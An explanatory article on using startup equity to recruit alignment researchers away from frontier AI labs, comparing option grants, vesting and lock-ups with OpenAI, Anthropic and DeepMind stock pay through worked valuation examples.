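# Equity compensation as a tool for recruiting alignment researchers away from frontier AI labs

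## What is startup equity, and why would an alignment company offer it?

Equity compensation is pay in the form of part-ownership of the employer. A company gives its staff shares, or a right to get shares later, on top of a salary, and the staff gain if the company becomes more valuable. Technology startups use it to hire people whose market salary they can't afford. In recent years, some people who work on AI safety have argued that equity could also help them recruit researchers from the few companies that build the most capable AI models.

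Alignment researchers work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. One branch of the field, interpretability, studies what happens inside a model. The work requires people who understand large models in detail, and three kinds of employer compete for them.

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general models. They have their own alignment teams and pay very well, with much of the pay in stock. Anthropic advertises its interpretability jobs with competitive pay and a program that matches the shares staff give to charity.

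Alignment startups are for-profit companies, separate from the frontier labs, that mainly do alignment research and pay staff partly in their own equity. The most common example is Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco that Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded in June 2024 (Mehta, 2025, *Goodfire*). Its *Research Scientist* listing offers $200,000 to $400,000 a year plus an unspecified amount of equity. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The legal form therefore doesn't distinguish a startup from a lab.

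Nonprofits rely mostly on grants and donations. Most AI safety organisations are nonprofits, including METR and Redwood, according to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026). A nonprofit has no owners, so it has no shares to offer.

### One grant, from offer to sale

Suppose an alignment startup has 12 million ordinary shares, including those set aside for staff. It offers a researcher a salary and 24,000 stock options, or 0.2% of the company. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes on the day of the grant, called the exercise price (or strike price). Carta's *How employee stock options work* (2026) explains that US tax rules require a private company to set this price no lower than the share's fair market value that day, which an independent appraiser estimates. If the exercise price and the market value are both $2, the researcher would gain nothing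 by using her options on her first day, since she would pay $2 for a share worth $2. She gains only if the shares rise in value after she joins.

Older companies more often grant restricted stock units, according to Carta's *Equity 101*. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once the holder, and sometimes the company, has met stated conditions. The holder pays no exercise price, so if the share price falls from $2 to $1, a unit is still worth $1, while an option to buy at $2 is worth nothing to someone who has to exercise it that day.

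The researcher's options become hers gradually, on a vesting schedule. The most common schedule runs for four years with a one-year cliff, which means that nothing vests in the first year. If she quits after eleven months, she leaves with no options. At twelve months 6,000 options vest at once, and after that 500 more vest each month. Any options that haven't vested when she leaves go back to the company.

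In her second year, venture capital investors buy 3 million new shares at $10 each, putting $30 million into the company. There are now 15 million shares in all, so her 0.2% falls to 0.16%. This fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares is called dilution. It needn't make her poorer, because the investors' price values the whole company at $150 million. But the percentage in an offer letter will shrink with each such round. The appraiser will also usually value her ordinary shares at less than $10 each, because the investors' shares are preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack.

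Suppose the appraiser values the shares at $5, and she thinks about leaving at the end of year two with 12,000 vested options. Turning them into shares would cost her $24,000. Under the less favourable of the two US tax treatments, the $36,000 difference between what she pays and the appraised value would also count as income that year, though she may be unable to sell any shares. If she leaves and doesn't buy the shares within a limited window, she loses the options. Carta, whose software tracks share ownership for startups, reports that in the last quarter of 2024 employees exercised only 32.2% of fully vested grants that would have shown a profit on paper.

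One way to turn the equity into cash is a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff of a private company may sell shares to investors at a set price. The company decides whether to hold one. If it does so at $8 a share, she makes $6 before tax on each vested option she sells.

Another is the sale of the whole company, and here the investors' rights start to matter. A liquidation preference is their right to be paid before ordinary shareholders. Fenwick's *Explanation of Certain Terms Used in Venture Financing Terms Survey* gives the example of a $30 million preference, under which the investors receive the first $30 million of the price and everyone else waits. Assume that the investors in the made-up startup may either take their $30 million or give up the preference and share the price in proportion, whichever pays them more. If the researcher has stayed four years and kept all her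 options, this is what she gets, before tax and leaving aside the cash that option holders pay in:

| Sale price | Investors receive | Each ordinary share receives | Her 24,000 options bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $30 million | $0 | $0 |
| $54 million | $30 million | $2 | $0 |
| $60 million | $30 million | $2.50 | $12,000 |
| $150 million | $30 million | $10 | $192,000 |
| $300 million | $60 million | $20 | $432,000 |

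So the company can sell for $54 million, a respectable price for a small research company, and four years of options pay nothing. At $60 million, taking 0.16% of the sale price and subtracting the exercise price gives $48,000, four times what the employee would get. In a much larger sale, even a tiny holding can be valuable. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI had looked at buying Goodfire. At $5 billion, a 0.01% holding would be worth about $500,000 before the exercise price and tax.

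The company might instead list on a stock market. Her shares would then have a public price, but she would probably have to wait for the end of a lock-up, a period after the listing during which insiders, including ordinary employees, may not sell. Most lock-ups last 180 days, according to *Initial Public Offerings Lockup Agreements*, a page for investors on a US government website. The price can change a lot in that time. Once the lock-up ends, she holds liquid stock, meaning shares she can sell for cash soon and at a known price.

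Suppose that on the day of the offer, the researcher sees a one-in-ten chance of the $300 million sale and expects nothing otherwise. The grant's average payout is then $43,200. Few people with rent to pay would value it that highly, because nine times out of ten it yields nothing. If she would swap the grant for a guaranteed $20,000, then $20,000 is her certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum a person would accept in place of a risky payment. Spread over four years of work, that is $5,000 a year.

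### The case for paying researchers in shares

Mawby and Landes (2026) argue in *AI Safety Needs Startups* that equity for early employees is "extremely useful for attracting top technical talent and is entirely unavailable to non-profits". They also expect many talented people to find a rising valuation and products with many users more gratifying than publishing research reports. If the company succeeds, they add, its early employees gain money and standing that they can use for new safety work.

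Mawby and Landes discuss a broader class of company than alignment startups. Much of their essay concerns firms that sell safety products, such as monitoring tools or filters that catch attacks on a model as they happen. They see sales as an advantage because a company learns from them whether anyone wants its work, while a grant-funded group can spend years on the wrong problem without finding out.

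AE Studio, a consulting company that also does alignment research, argues for founding many more alignment-driven startups. It expects most to fail and a few to matter enormously. It thinks a for-profit can raise investment money that would never be donated, and that it fosters what AE Studio calls an ownership mentality. It also argues that many people with ordinary engineering skills would like to help with AI safety, and that more safety companies would give them an alternative to working at companies that advance AI capabilities. It says the same of "mercenaries", people who care little about the mission and would join for the job itself.

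In December 2023, half a year before Goodfire existed, Eric Ho argued in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* that a company with venture capital could grow far faster than a nonprofit because it wouldn't depend on donors' generosity, and that it would draw on a different pool of talent. He conceded that any such company has a fairly low chance of success. The post doesn't mention staff equity, but a company that sells shares to investors can also give shares to researchers, and the investors' money and the prices they pay make those shares look worth having.

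In *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay from the charitable funding platform Manifund, Carol writes that for-profits can include equity in a pay package and have more latitude to pay market rates "without scrutiny". In the discussion that followed, a Manifund colleague also defended equity as a way to record who deserves credit. The colleague argued that a founder who does something valuable for a nonprofit has to hope that grantmakers notice, whereas shares put a number on the founder's contribution. A grantmaker at Longview, which directs philanthropic money, replied that companies misassign credit too, and that many senior engineers have contributed more than their chief executive for a tiny fraction of the pay.

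Nearly all of these people have a stake in the answer. Mawby is building an AI safety company, and Landes works for BlueDot, a training organisation that helps people start such companies. AE Studio recruits would-be founders, and Ho runs Goodfire. They may still be right, and may have chosen this work because they believed the argument. But the case has come mostly from people who found or support companies, and much less from researchers who have chosen between a startup's shares and a lab's offer.

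### Three claims to test

The case for equity as a recruiting tool needs three things to be true, and its supporters tend to run them together:

1. Equity closes the pay gap with the labs.
2. Nonprofits cannot close it.
3. Researchers paid this way stay free to do alignment work.

The pay-gap claim is harder to satisfy than it sounds because the labs pay in equity too. A startup's options have to make up for both lab stock and lab salary in the eyes of a researcher who can do the arithmetic above. If the claim holds, some people with lab offers should be choosing startups partly because of the shares. A researcher who would have moved for the work without the options isn't evidence for the claim.

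Nonprofits can't legally grant shares, so their ability to close the gap by other means depends on cash. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* notes that bonuses and equity often exceed an exceptional person's base salary. Nonprofits offer almost none of this extra pay, so the best candidates give up the most by joining. The paper urges nonprofits to look for ways around this, starting with higher salaries. US law limits nonprofit pay to what is reasonable, but that can still be high. The Longview grantmaker mentioned the chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who earns $1.7 million a year.

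Supporters offer the least argument for the freedom claim, which is in tension with the pay-gap claim. The researcher's options pay off only if the company becomes valuable, and a company can become valuable by doing something other than alignment research. *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* warns that for-profits "massively distort your incentives", because customers usually want their own lives improved and don't care whether the purchase helps the world. Nonprofits also adapt to please their funders, but those funders tend to share the goal. Mawby and Landes accept that markets pull companies away from safety. They reply that academics and grant-funded groups also drift, towards prestigious publications and whatever pleases a grantmaker, and that a company is right to drift away from a bad plan.

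Marius, of the research organisation Apollo, described the mechanism in a reply to Ho's post. A company might build a product to subsidise its safety research, then move its best people onto the product because survival depends on it. Or it might set out to test the most dangerous models and find that far more customers want tests of ordinary ones. Each step is easy to justify at the time, but the company ends up with some investors who came only for the product and some staff who only want to ship it. Ho agreed that the business model was critical. As safeguards, his post had already proposed earning money in ways that serve the mission, as far as possible, and incorporating as a public benefit corporation. Apollo, which began as a nonprofit, has since spun off a for-profit company. Carol reports that Apollo said it did so to be able to scale up.

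## What do frontier labs pay, and how easily can staff sell their stock?

OpenAI's stock-based pay averages about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees, according to TechSpot, which draws on figures OpenAI gave its investors. That appears to be the amount for 2025 alone, because the implied total of $6 billion is close to the projected total for that year. TechSpot puts the projection at 46% of revenue, which is $5.8 billion based on the $12.7 billion in revenue that Fortune (2025) reported in August OpenAI was expecting.

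This is far more than technology companies used to pay before they went public. The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI's average was 34 times the typical level at 18 other large tech firms. Adjusted for inflation, Google paid about a seventh as much as OpenAI in 2003, the year before it went public.

The average OpenAI employee gets stock worth $1.5 million a year on top of salary. An alignment startup that matched an OpenAI salary would still have to offer options worth $6 million over a four-year grant to make up for that stock. Goodfire's advertised salaries stop at $400,000.

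How well the average fits an alignment researcher is mostly guesswork. It's a mean over the whole company, including lawyers and salespeople, and a few enormous grants can pull it well above what most people receive. It also combines safety researchers with capabilities researchers, who work on making models more powerful. Safety researchers could plausibly get more than the average, because rivals compete hardest for research staff, but still less than their capabilities colleagues. The $1.5 million is therefore only a rough indication of what a startup has to compete with.

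Meta's famous offers of 2025 are a worse guide to the pay an alignment startup would have to compete with. TechSpot reports that Meta offered senior AI researchers and executives hundreds of millions of dollars each, and as much as $1 billion in a few cases. In October, Fortune (2025) described nine-figure packages for Meta's new "superintelligence" team. More than 20 OpenAI employees, about one in 200, went to Meta. Meta was hiring people to build stronger models, so an alignment startup would rarely have to beat such an offer. But Meta's hiring probably raised pay even for people it never contacted, since OpenAI responded in August with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions.

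### OpenAI's stock vests fast and sells slowly

In December 2025 OpenAI dropped its vesting cliff, so new hires now start earning stock from their first day. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes the old cliff as the standard one year, while TechSpot reports that it was six months. Under either version, someone on the average package who quit after five months would have left with no stock, but would now keep about $625,000 worth if it vests evenly.

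Walker, who runs the data insights team at Carta, thinks OpenAI dropped its one-year vesting cliff because it would rather have someone leave after six months with a lot of money than miss out on a top researcher. Walker expects most startups to keep the cliff. Recruits who join an alignment startup with a cliff risk losing up to a year's equity if the job doesn't work out, a risk OpenAI's recruits no longer take.

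Vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell. OpenAI staff have mostly had to wait for tender offers, and the company decides when to hold them and who may take part. Fortune reported in August 2025 that only current and former employees who had spent at least two years at the company could sell in that year's offer. If OpenAI kept to those terms, a new hire could own shares within weeks but be unable to sell any until they had worked there for two years.

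OpenAI staff sold $1.5 billion of stock in a 2024 offer and $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. In August 2026 they sold about $7 billion more at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese financial news article *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (金融界, 2026). Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought the shares in earlier offers, but this time OpenAI bought them itself. The price matched that of the March funding round, in which investors put in $122 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

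In OpenAI's 2025 offer, staff sold less than two-thirds of the amount they were allowed to sell. Fortune reported in October that the company had allowed sales of more than $10 billion.

A stock market listing would end staff's dependence on tender offers, but OpenAI keeps putting it off. It reportedly filed confidentially for one in June 2026 (MENA Startup Digest, *OpenAI reportedly completes $7B employee share buyback at $852B valuation*). By September its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

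### Anthropic's staff held on to their shares

Anthropic arranged a tender offer in February 2026. Current and former employees with at least a year at the company could sell stock at a valuation of about $350 billion, and outside investors were ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of it, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* (2026).

They sold less than the investors wanted to buy. One possible reason, according to 金融界, citing The Information, is that some employees expected a better price after a listing. Others may have had no use for the cash or wanted to put off the tax. But an employee who turns down a cash offer for her shares must think they're worth keeping at that price. A startup therefore can't assume that lab staff discount their illiquid stock as steeply as the cautious researcher in the earlier example discounted her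 options.

Employees who waited to sell made large gains on paper. Anthropic's February funding round valued the company at $380 billion, including the new money. In May, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, or $900 billion before the new money. Investors' money adds to the valuation without making existing shares worth more, so the rise in share price is the change from $380 billion to $900 billion. Each share was therefore worth about 2.4 times as much after three months. By the November listing, at a headline value of $1.5 trillion, the same calculation gives about 3.4 times the February price. An employee who declined to sell $1 million of stock in the tender offer would have held roughly $3.4 million.

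### The listing and its lock-up

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a sale to investors at $83 each. The sale gave staff little chance to cash out. Anthropic (2026) reported the next day that existing holders had sold only 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares on offer, or about 2%, and that the company had sold the rest.

The lock-up is longer and more complicated than the usual 180 days. In MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Michael Kramer took these dates from the prospectus, the document that a company must give investors before it lists:

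| Earliest date for sales | Shares that holders may then sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day | up to 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

Further releases follow each earnings report, about two weeks apart, until holders can sell everything. Kramer expects this to take about a year.

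The first release covered current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders, and was capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the 315 million shares were worth about $30.6 billion, twice what OpenAI's staff had sold in the three tender offers. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those shares the group sold.

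*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that non-founder employees may sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Fore mentions no employee release between the listing and those results, so the December to February dates are probably mainly for other shareholders. If the percentages apply to each employee's own holding, someone who had $10 million of fully vested stock at the listing could sell $1 million at once and $3.5 million after the results, but would have to wait longer to sell the remaining $5.5 million. An employee with only unvested restricted stock units had no shares to sell on the first day.

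Waiting to sell is risky. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 on their second day. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that they fell below the listing price within five days. *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that they went as low as $73.85 and then closed at $106.45 on November 30. An employee's locked-up shares could therefore have gained 44% in about a week, and a loss of that size was just as possible.

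### The $232 billion

When Anthropic listed, news outlets reported that its 5,300 employees held equity worth a combined $232 billion. The figure comes from two share counts in the final prospectus, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026): 1,774,342,693 shares behind outstanding stock options and 1,026,660,010 behind restricted stock units. At $83 each, these 2.8 billion shares are worth $232.5 billion, or a mean of $43.9 million per employee.

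The average employee would take home less than this. Exercising the options, at an average price of $2.91, costs $5.2 billion in total, or about $1 million per employee, and tax takes much more than that.

The restricted stock units are a bigger problem, because they account for $85.2 billion of the total and their holders hadn't worked long enough to receive the shares by the day of the listing. Without these units, and after subtracting the exercise cost, the mean drops to $26.8 million. Some of the options may also be unvested, which would make even this figure too high.

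The division also uses the 5,300 people employed on September 30, while the awards may include options that former employees and consultants still hold. But the total leaves out shares that people already own, such as those they got by exercising options earlier. The lock-up terms allow a rough estimate of these shares. If 315 million shares are 10% of what the non-founder group holds, the group holds about 3.15 billion, some 350 million more than the options and stock units account for.

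A new recruit could learn very little from even a correct mean, because the holdings are so unequal. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates from Hill.com that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million and that 600 early employees had more than $100 million. Fore, citing CNBC, puts the last group at 400 or more. These estimates come from models, since the prospectus gives only totals. If they're about right, slightly over half the staff hold more than $10 million, so the median is probably close to $10 million, which is less than a quarter of the mean. The top 600 would hold at least $60 billion between them.

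Most of this wealth comes from joining early. An option at the average exercise price lets its holder pay $2.91 for a share that investors bought for $83, more than 28 times as much. New hires can't get that price. An option granted on the day of the listing would have had an exercise price of about $83 and no immediate value. Someone who received $1 million of restricted stock units that day had $1 million of unvested stock, while someone who had received the same amount at the February valuation had about $3.4 million.

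An alignment startup therefore competes with one of two quite different packages, depending on whom it wants to hire, and the $44 million figure doesn't measure either. A researcher with offers from both the startup and a lab will compare the startup's grant with a new grant from the lab at today's share price. A researcher already at the lab will compare it with the unvested part of her old grant, which may have multiplied in value since she joined. She keeps her vested shares whichever job she takes. A later section discusses whether owning them makes her more willing to leave.

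### How liquid each lab's stock is today

Google DeepMind's staff have the easiest stock to sell. They receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google has been publicly traded since 2004. Once the shares vest, staff can sell them at the market price without waiting for a tender offer or the end of a post-listing lock-up, as long as they follow the company's trading rules and don't trade on inside information. But DeepMind is one part of a huge company that also earns money from search advertising and cloud computing, so its researchers can't expect a research breakthrough to multiply the value of their shares the way Anthropic's growth did for its early staff. A startup that wants to hire from DeepMind has to beat stock that is close to cash, but it can offer a chance of a much bigger gain.

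As of early December 2026, Anthropic's stock has had a public price for just over two weeks. Under the employee terms that Fore describes, non-founder staff have been able to sell up to 10% of their holdings, and the next large release of shares from the lock-up will come after the 2026 results. The lock-up hardly matters for someone who joins now if her grant vests over several years, because most of it will arrive after the restrictions have ended. From then on, her stock will be about as easy to sell as Alphabet's, though its price may swing more.

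OpenAI's stock is the hardest of the three to sell. It has no public price, and staff who want cash must wait for another tender offer or find a private buyer. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. Employees can value their shares using August's $852 billion valuation or the $1.25 trillion OpenAI is now seeking, which is nearly 50% higher.

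## When is a startup's equity offer worth more than a lab package?

A researcher with a lab offer can multiply the number of shares by a recent price and get a fair idea of what the stock is worth. With a startup's offer, she has to guess how the company will end. It might close, sell for a modest sum or become worth billions. The usual method is to list the possible endings, work out what the grant would pay in each, and average the payouts, giving more weight to the likelier endings:

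Expected payout = Σₖ pₖ × max(0, f × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (Vₖ − Pₖ) − X)

For each ending k, pₖ is its probability, Vₖ is the price of the whole company, and Pₖ is the liquidation preference that investors take first. Her grant is a share f of the company, each later funding round dilutes it by a fraction d, and exercising all her options costs X. The "max" sets the lowest payout at zero, because nobody has to exercise an option at a loss.

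The hypothetical startup from earlier provides a check on the formula. In the $300 million sale, P is zero, and the researcher gets 0.2% × 0.8 × $300 million, less the $48,000 exercise cost, or $432,000 as before. In the $60 million sale, the formula gives her nothing, but she would actually get $12,000, because investors who take their preference leave the rest of the price to the ordinary shareholders, and her share of that is the original 0.2%. The formula therefore slightly understates the payout from small sales.

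### Goodfire with hindsight

Goodfire doesn't publish the size of its grants, so the ones in this example are illustrative. The first valuation, $200 million, is also an assumption, because Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, from April 2025, doesn't give one. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the new investors got 12% of the company and everyone else's percentage shrank by 12%. The last price comes from The Information, which reported in November that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for $5 billion or more.

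| Grant | Value when granted | Value at $1.25 billion | Value at $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, April 2025 | $0.6 million | $3.3 million | $13.2 million |
| 0.048%, February 2026 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |

Both recruits could have been told that their shares were worth $0.6 million, but the one who joined ten months earlier ends up with more than five times as much. These are paper values, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. If the appraiser valued ordinary shares at a third of the investors' price on each grant date, exercising either grant in full would cost $0.2 million. Vesting matters more, because by November 2026 the first recruit would have vested 19 months out of 48, or about $5.2 million of the $13.2 million. What happened to the rest would depend on the terms of the sale.

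Startups know that a high valuation makes their shares less attractive to recruits. *For AI startups, a billion-dollar dilemma* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2024) reports that William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, was putting off a funding round partly because a steep jump in valuation could hurt hiring. One investor in the article described companies racing to sign a strong researcher before the next round closed. Another, Jett Fein, doubted that valuation matters so much, since the best people look for the best companies and those have high valuations. Fein has a point, because a good funding round can improve a startup's odds of success, but a recruit who joins after the round still needs a much bigger exit to make the same money.

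Goodfire is a winner chosen with hindsight. In April 2025 it was ten months old, and a researcher could have joined a different interpretability startup. Contrary Research lists several competitors, including Tilde, which was founded the same year as Goodfire and had raised $8 million. The odds in the next table are invented, but they're closer to what a recruit had to consider at the time. The table assumes the same 0.3% grant and 12% dilution.

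| Ending | Chance | Payout after exercise cost |
|---|---|---|
| Closes, or sells for less than investors are owed | 70% | $0 |
| Sells for $400 million, with $150 million going to investors first | 15% | $0.46 million |
| Sells for $1.25 billion | 10% | $3.1 million |
| Sells for $5 billion | 5% | $13.0 million |

The weighted average is about $1.0 million, and almost two-thirds of it comes from the 5% chance of a $5 billion sale. If she instead puts the chance of that sale at 10% and the chance of getting nothing at 65%, the average rises to $1.7 million. Hardly anyone can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance for a company with a few dozen staff. Two sensible people can therefore value the same offer very differently, and the startup will tend to hire the more optimistic one.

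### The price at which the startup catches up

Averaging over a list of endings requires many guesses. It's often easier to work backwards and ask how much the company would have to sell for. Suppose it either sells for V, with probability p, or pays her nothing. The startup's grant matches lab stock worth L when p × (f × (1 − d) × V − X) = L. Solving for the sale price gives:

V = (L ÷ p + X) ÷ (f × (1 − d))

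In this example, L is $6 million, or four years of OpenAI's average stock pay, and both employers pay the same salary. After 12% dilution, the 0.3% grant is 0.264% of the company. If the sale were certain, the price would need to be $2.3 billion for the grant to match L. The table shows what happens when the sale is uncertain, and when the lab's share price changes before the researcher gets her stock.

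| Chance of a big sale | Lab stock halves | Lab stock stays flat | Lab stock doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 25% | $4.6 billion | $9.2 billion | $18.3 billion |
| 10% | $11.4 billion | $22.8 billion | $45.5 billion |

Even a $5 billion price would have justified choosing Goodfire over a lab only for someone who thought the company had about an even chance of reaching it and expected lab stock to stay flat. That would have been a bold view of a company valued at $200 million. The February 2026 recruit is much worse off. With a 25% chance of success, her 0.048% stake matches the lab package only if the company sells for about $50 billion.

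The lab offer may be smaller than the OpenAI average. If it is $2 million of stock, the April 2025 recruit with a 25% chance of a sale needs the startup to sell for $3.1 billion to match it in expected value.

The startup can also offer more shares. If it had a 25% chance of selling for $5 billion, matching $6 million of lab stock would have required a grant of about 0.55% in April 2025, which is reasonable for an early hire. In February 2026 it would have required 0.52%, but by then that stake was worth $6.5 million at the investors' price, and ten such grants would have used up 5% of the company. A young startup can make this kind of offer to a few people, but it gets harder to repeat as the company grows.

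Taxes can lower the price the startup must reach to match the lab's offer, while delay raises it. In the US, stock units from a lab count as ordinary income when the shares arrive. A startup employee who buys her shares early and holds them long enough may pay the lower long-term capital gains rate on most of her profit. If she'd pay 45% on the lab stock and 30% on the startup's, the required price drops from the table's $9.2 billion to $7.2 billion. But lab stock that vests evenly over four years arrives after two years on average, while the startup might take six years to sell. If she wants an additional 8% for each of the four extra years she waits, the required price rises to $9.8 billion.

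A researcher's chance of leaving before her equity vests makes little difference to how the two grants compare if it's the same at both employers. If she expects to stay for two years of a four-year vesting schedule, she would count half of each grant. The startup's grant is still worse in one respect, because she may have to pay to exercise her options when she leaves.

The calculation changes much more if she can leave when the startup is failing. So far it has assumed that she stays for four years regardless and gives up all $6 million of the lab's stock. Suppose instead that she can tell after one year whether the company will succeed, and that if it won't, a lab will hire her on the original terms. Then failure costs her one year of lab stock, or $1.5 million. If the lab's stock price stays flat, the required sale price falls from $9.2 billion to $4.1 billion with a 25% chance of success,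 and from $22.8 billion to $7.5 billion with a 10% chance. One year is optimistic, since a failing startup can survive for a long time on investors' money. Still, a researcher whom the labs would gladly rehire can reasonably take a gamble that would be foolish for someone with only one chance at a lab job.

### Lab stock can multiply too

Startup recruiters used to argue that the big company pays more now, but only the startup's shares can multiply. In 2024, Matthew Schulman, chief executive of the pay-data company Pave, used OpenAI to show how hard large gains become at a high valuation. He told Goldman and Garfinkle that shares in OpenAI, then worth about $90 billion, could rise tenfold only if the company became worth about a trillion dollars.

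OpenAI is now raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, nearly 14 times Schulman's figure. The increase took two and a half years. The shares rose less than the valuation because part of the increase is money that investors put in.

Anthropic's shares did about as well from February to November 2026 as those of Goodfire, one of the most successful alignment startups. Someone who got $0.6 million of Anthropic stock units in February would have had about $2.0 million at November's listing price, or $2.6 million at the closing price on November 30. The February recruit at Goodfire would have had $2.2 million after exercise costs, but only if OpenAI had bought the company for $5 billion.

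The lab grant would also usually be much larger at the start. The April 2025 Goodfire recruit with the 22-fold gain would get $13.0 million if the company sold for $5 billion. A $6 million lab grant would only have to grow 2.2-fold to match that, and Anthropic's shares rose more than that in those nine months. So even a successful startup picked with hindsight would pay this recruit less than a lab that also did well.

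Someone joining a lab today shouldn't necessarily expect the same. A tenfold rise from here would make OpenAI worth $12.5 trillion. The price can also fall. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors cut their commitments to OpenAI during an October sell-off in AI stocks, and that Alphabet's shares lost 12% in one day that week. Startups probably offer a better chance of a very large multiple now than the labs do. But a $0.6 million grant has to grow 11-fold to gain $6 million, while a $6 million grant only has to double.

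### What risk does to the value

In all of these calculations, a 25% chance of $24 million is worth the same as a guaranteed $6 million, but most people would much rather have the guaranteed $6 million. The certainty equivalent measures this preference. It is the guaranteed amount a person would value as much as the gamble.

In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) compared the cash that founders of venture-backed companies received over about 20 years with what a risk-free salaried job would have paid. Founders got a below-market salary and, on average, $5.8 million when the company went public or was acquired. But almost three-quarters of them got nothing at that point, while a few got more than a billion dollars. Hall and Woodward found that, for a founder with ordinary caution about risk, the gamble was worth only slightly more than zero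 when the company launched.

By ordinary caution they mean a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two. With that coefficient, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar a quarter as much. The satisfaction she gets from wealth w can then be written as −1/w. If she has w million dollars apart from the grant, her certainty equivalent C for a 25% chance of $24 million solves:

1 ÷ (w + C) = 0.25 ÷ (w + 24) + 0.75 ÷ w

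The next table compares the startup gamble with a risky lab grant that is equally likely to end up worth $3 million or $9 million. Both average $6 million.

| Wealth apart from the grant | What the startup grant is worth to her | What the lab grant is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $0.16 million | $4.6 million |
| $1 million | $0.32 million | $4.7 million |
| $10 million | $2.1 million | $5.4 million |
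| $50 million | $4.4 million | $5.8 million |

For the researcher with $0.5 million, the startup grant loses nearly all its value. With a 25% chance of success, the grant is worth at most a third of her other wealth under this formula, however large the payout, so there is no break-even sale price.

That result is partly an artifact of the formula, and the valuations change a lot with small changes in risk aversion. With a risk-aversion coefficient of one instead of two, she would value the startup grant at about $0.8 million. Her wealth should also include her expected future earnings, which are large for an AI researcher, so the $0.5 million row is too pessimistic for most people with a lab offer. But she would have to be very tolerant of risk to value the two grants equally.

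A startup employee earns a higher salary than a founder, so she risks less if the company fails, but she owns a much smaller share if it succeeds. Hall and Woodward compared founding a startup with taking a job that pays a safe salary, but an alignment researcher's alternative is a lab job that pays millions in stock, which makes the startup look worse.

Ewens and Stanton (2020) found that founders' cash pay rises substantially once the company has developed its first product, so the risky period may be short. In their model, the expected time to a first product is critical to whether people with high salaries will found companies. A similar argument applies to a researcher who can return to a lab after a year. If failure leaves her with $4.5 million of lab stock over the remaining three years, and lab stock holds its price, even the researcher with $0.5 million values the startup route at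 about $5.7 million. She would get $6 million by staying at the lab throughout, so being able to return matters more to her than the size of the option grant.

### Options are an expensive way to pay cautious people

When a startup grants options, it gives up the money it could have raised by selling those shares to investors. *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives* (Hall and Murphy, 2002) studies the gap between what options cost a company and what they're worth to the recipient. An employee can't sell her options and usually can't buy protection against a fall in the price, so she bears risks that an investor could avoid by spreading her money over many companies.

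Standard pricing formulas, such as Black–Scholes, give a reasonable estimate of what options cost the company but overstate their value to the holder. NBER's *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, a summary of research by Hall and Murphy, reports that the gap is widest for people who are cautious or have most of their wealth in the company. Hall and Murphy used data on executives at large listed companies, whose shares are much safer than a startup's, so the gap at an alignment startup is probably wider.

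Research has found that restricted stock can be better than options when it replaces cash, while options give stronger incentives when they are added to existing pay. A startup that hires from a lab asks the researcher to give up cash or something close to it, so the case for restricted stock seems to apply. But stock in a highly valued company can bring a tax bill before the researcher can sell it.

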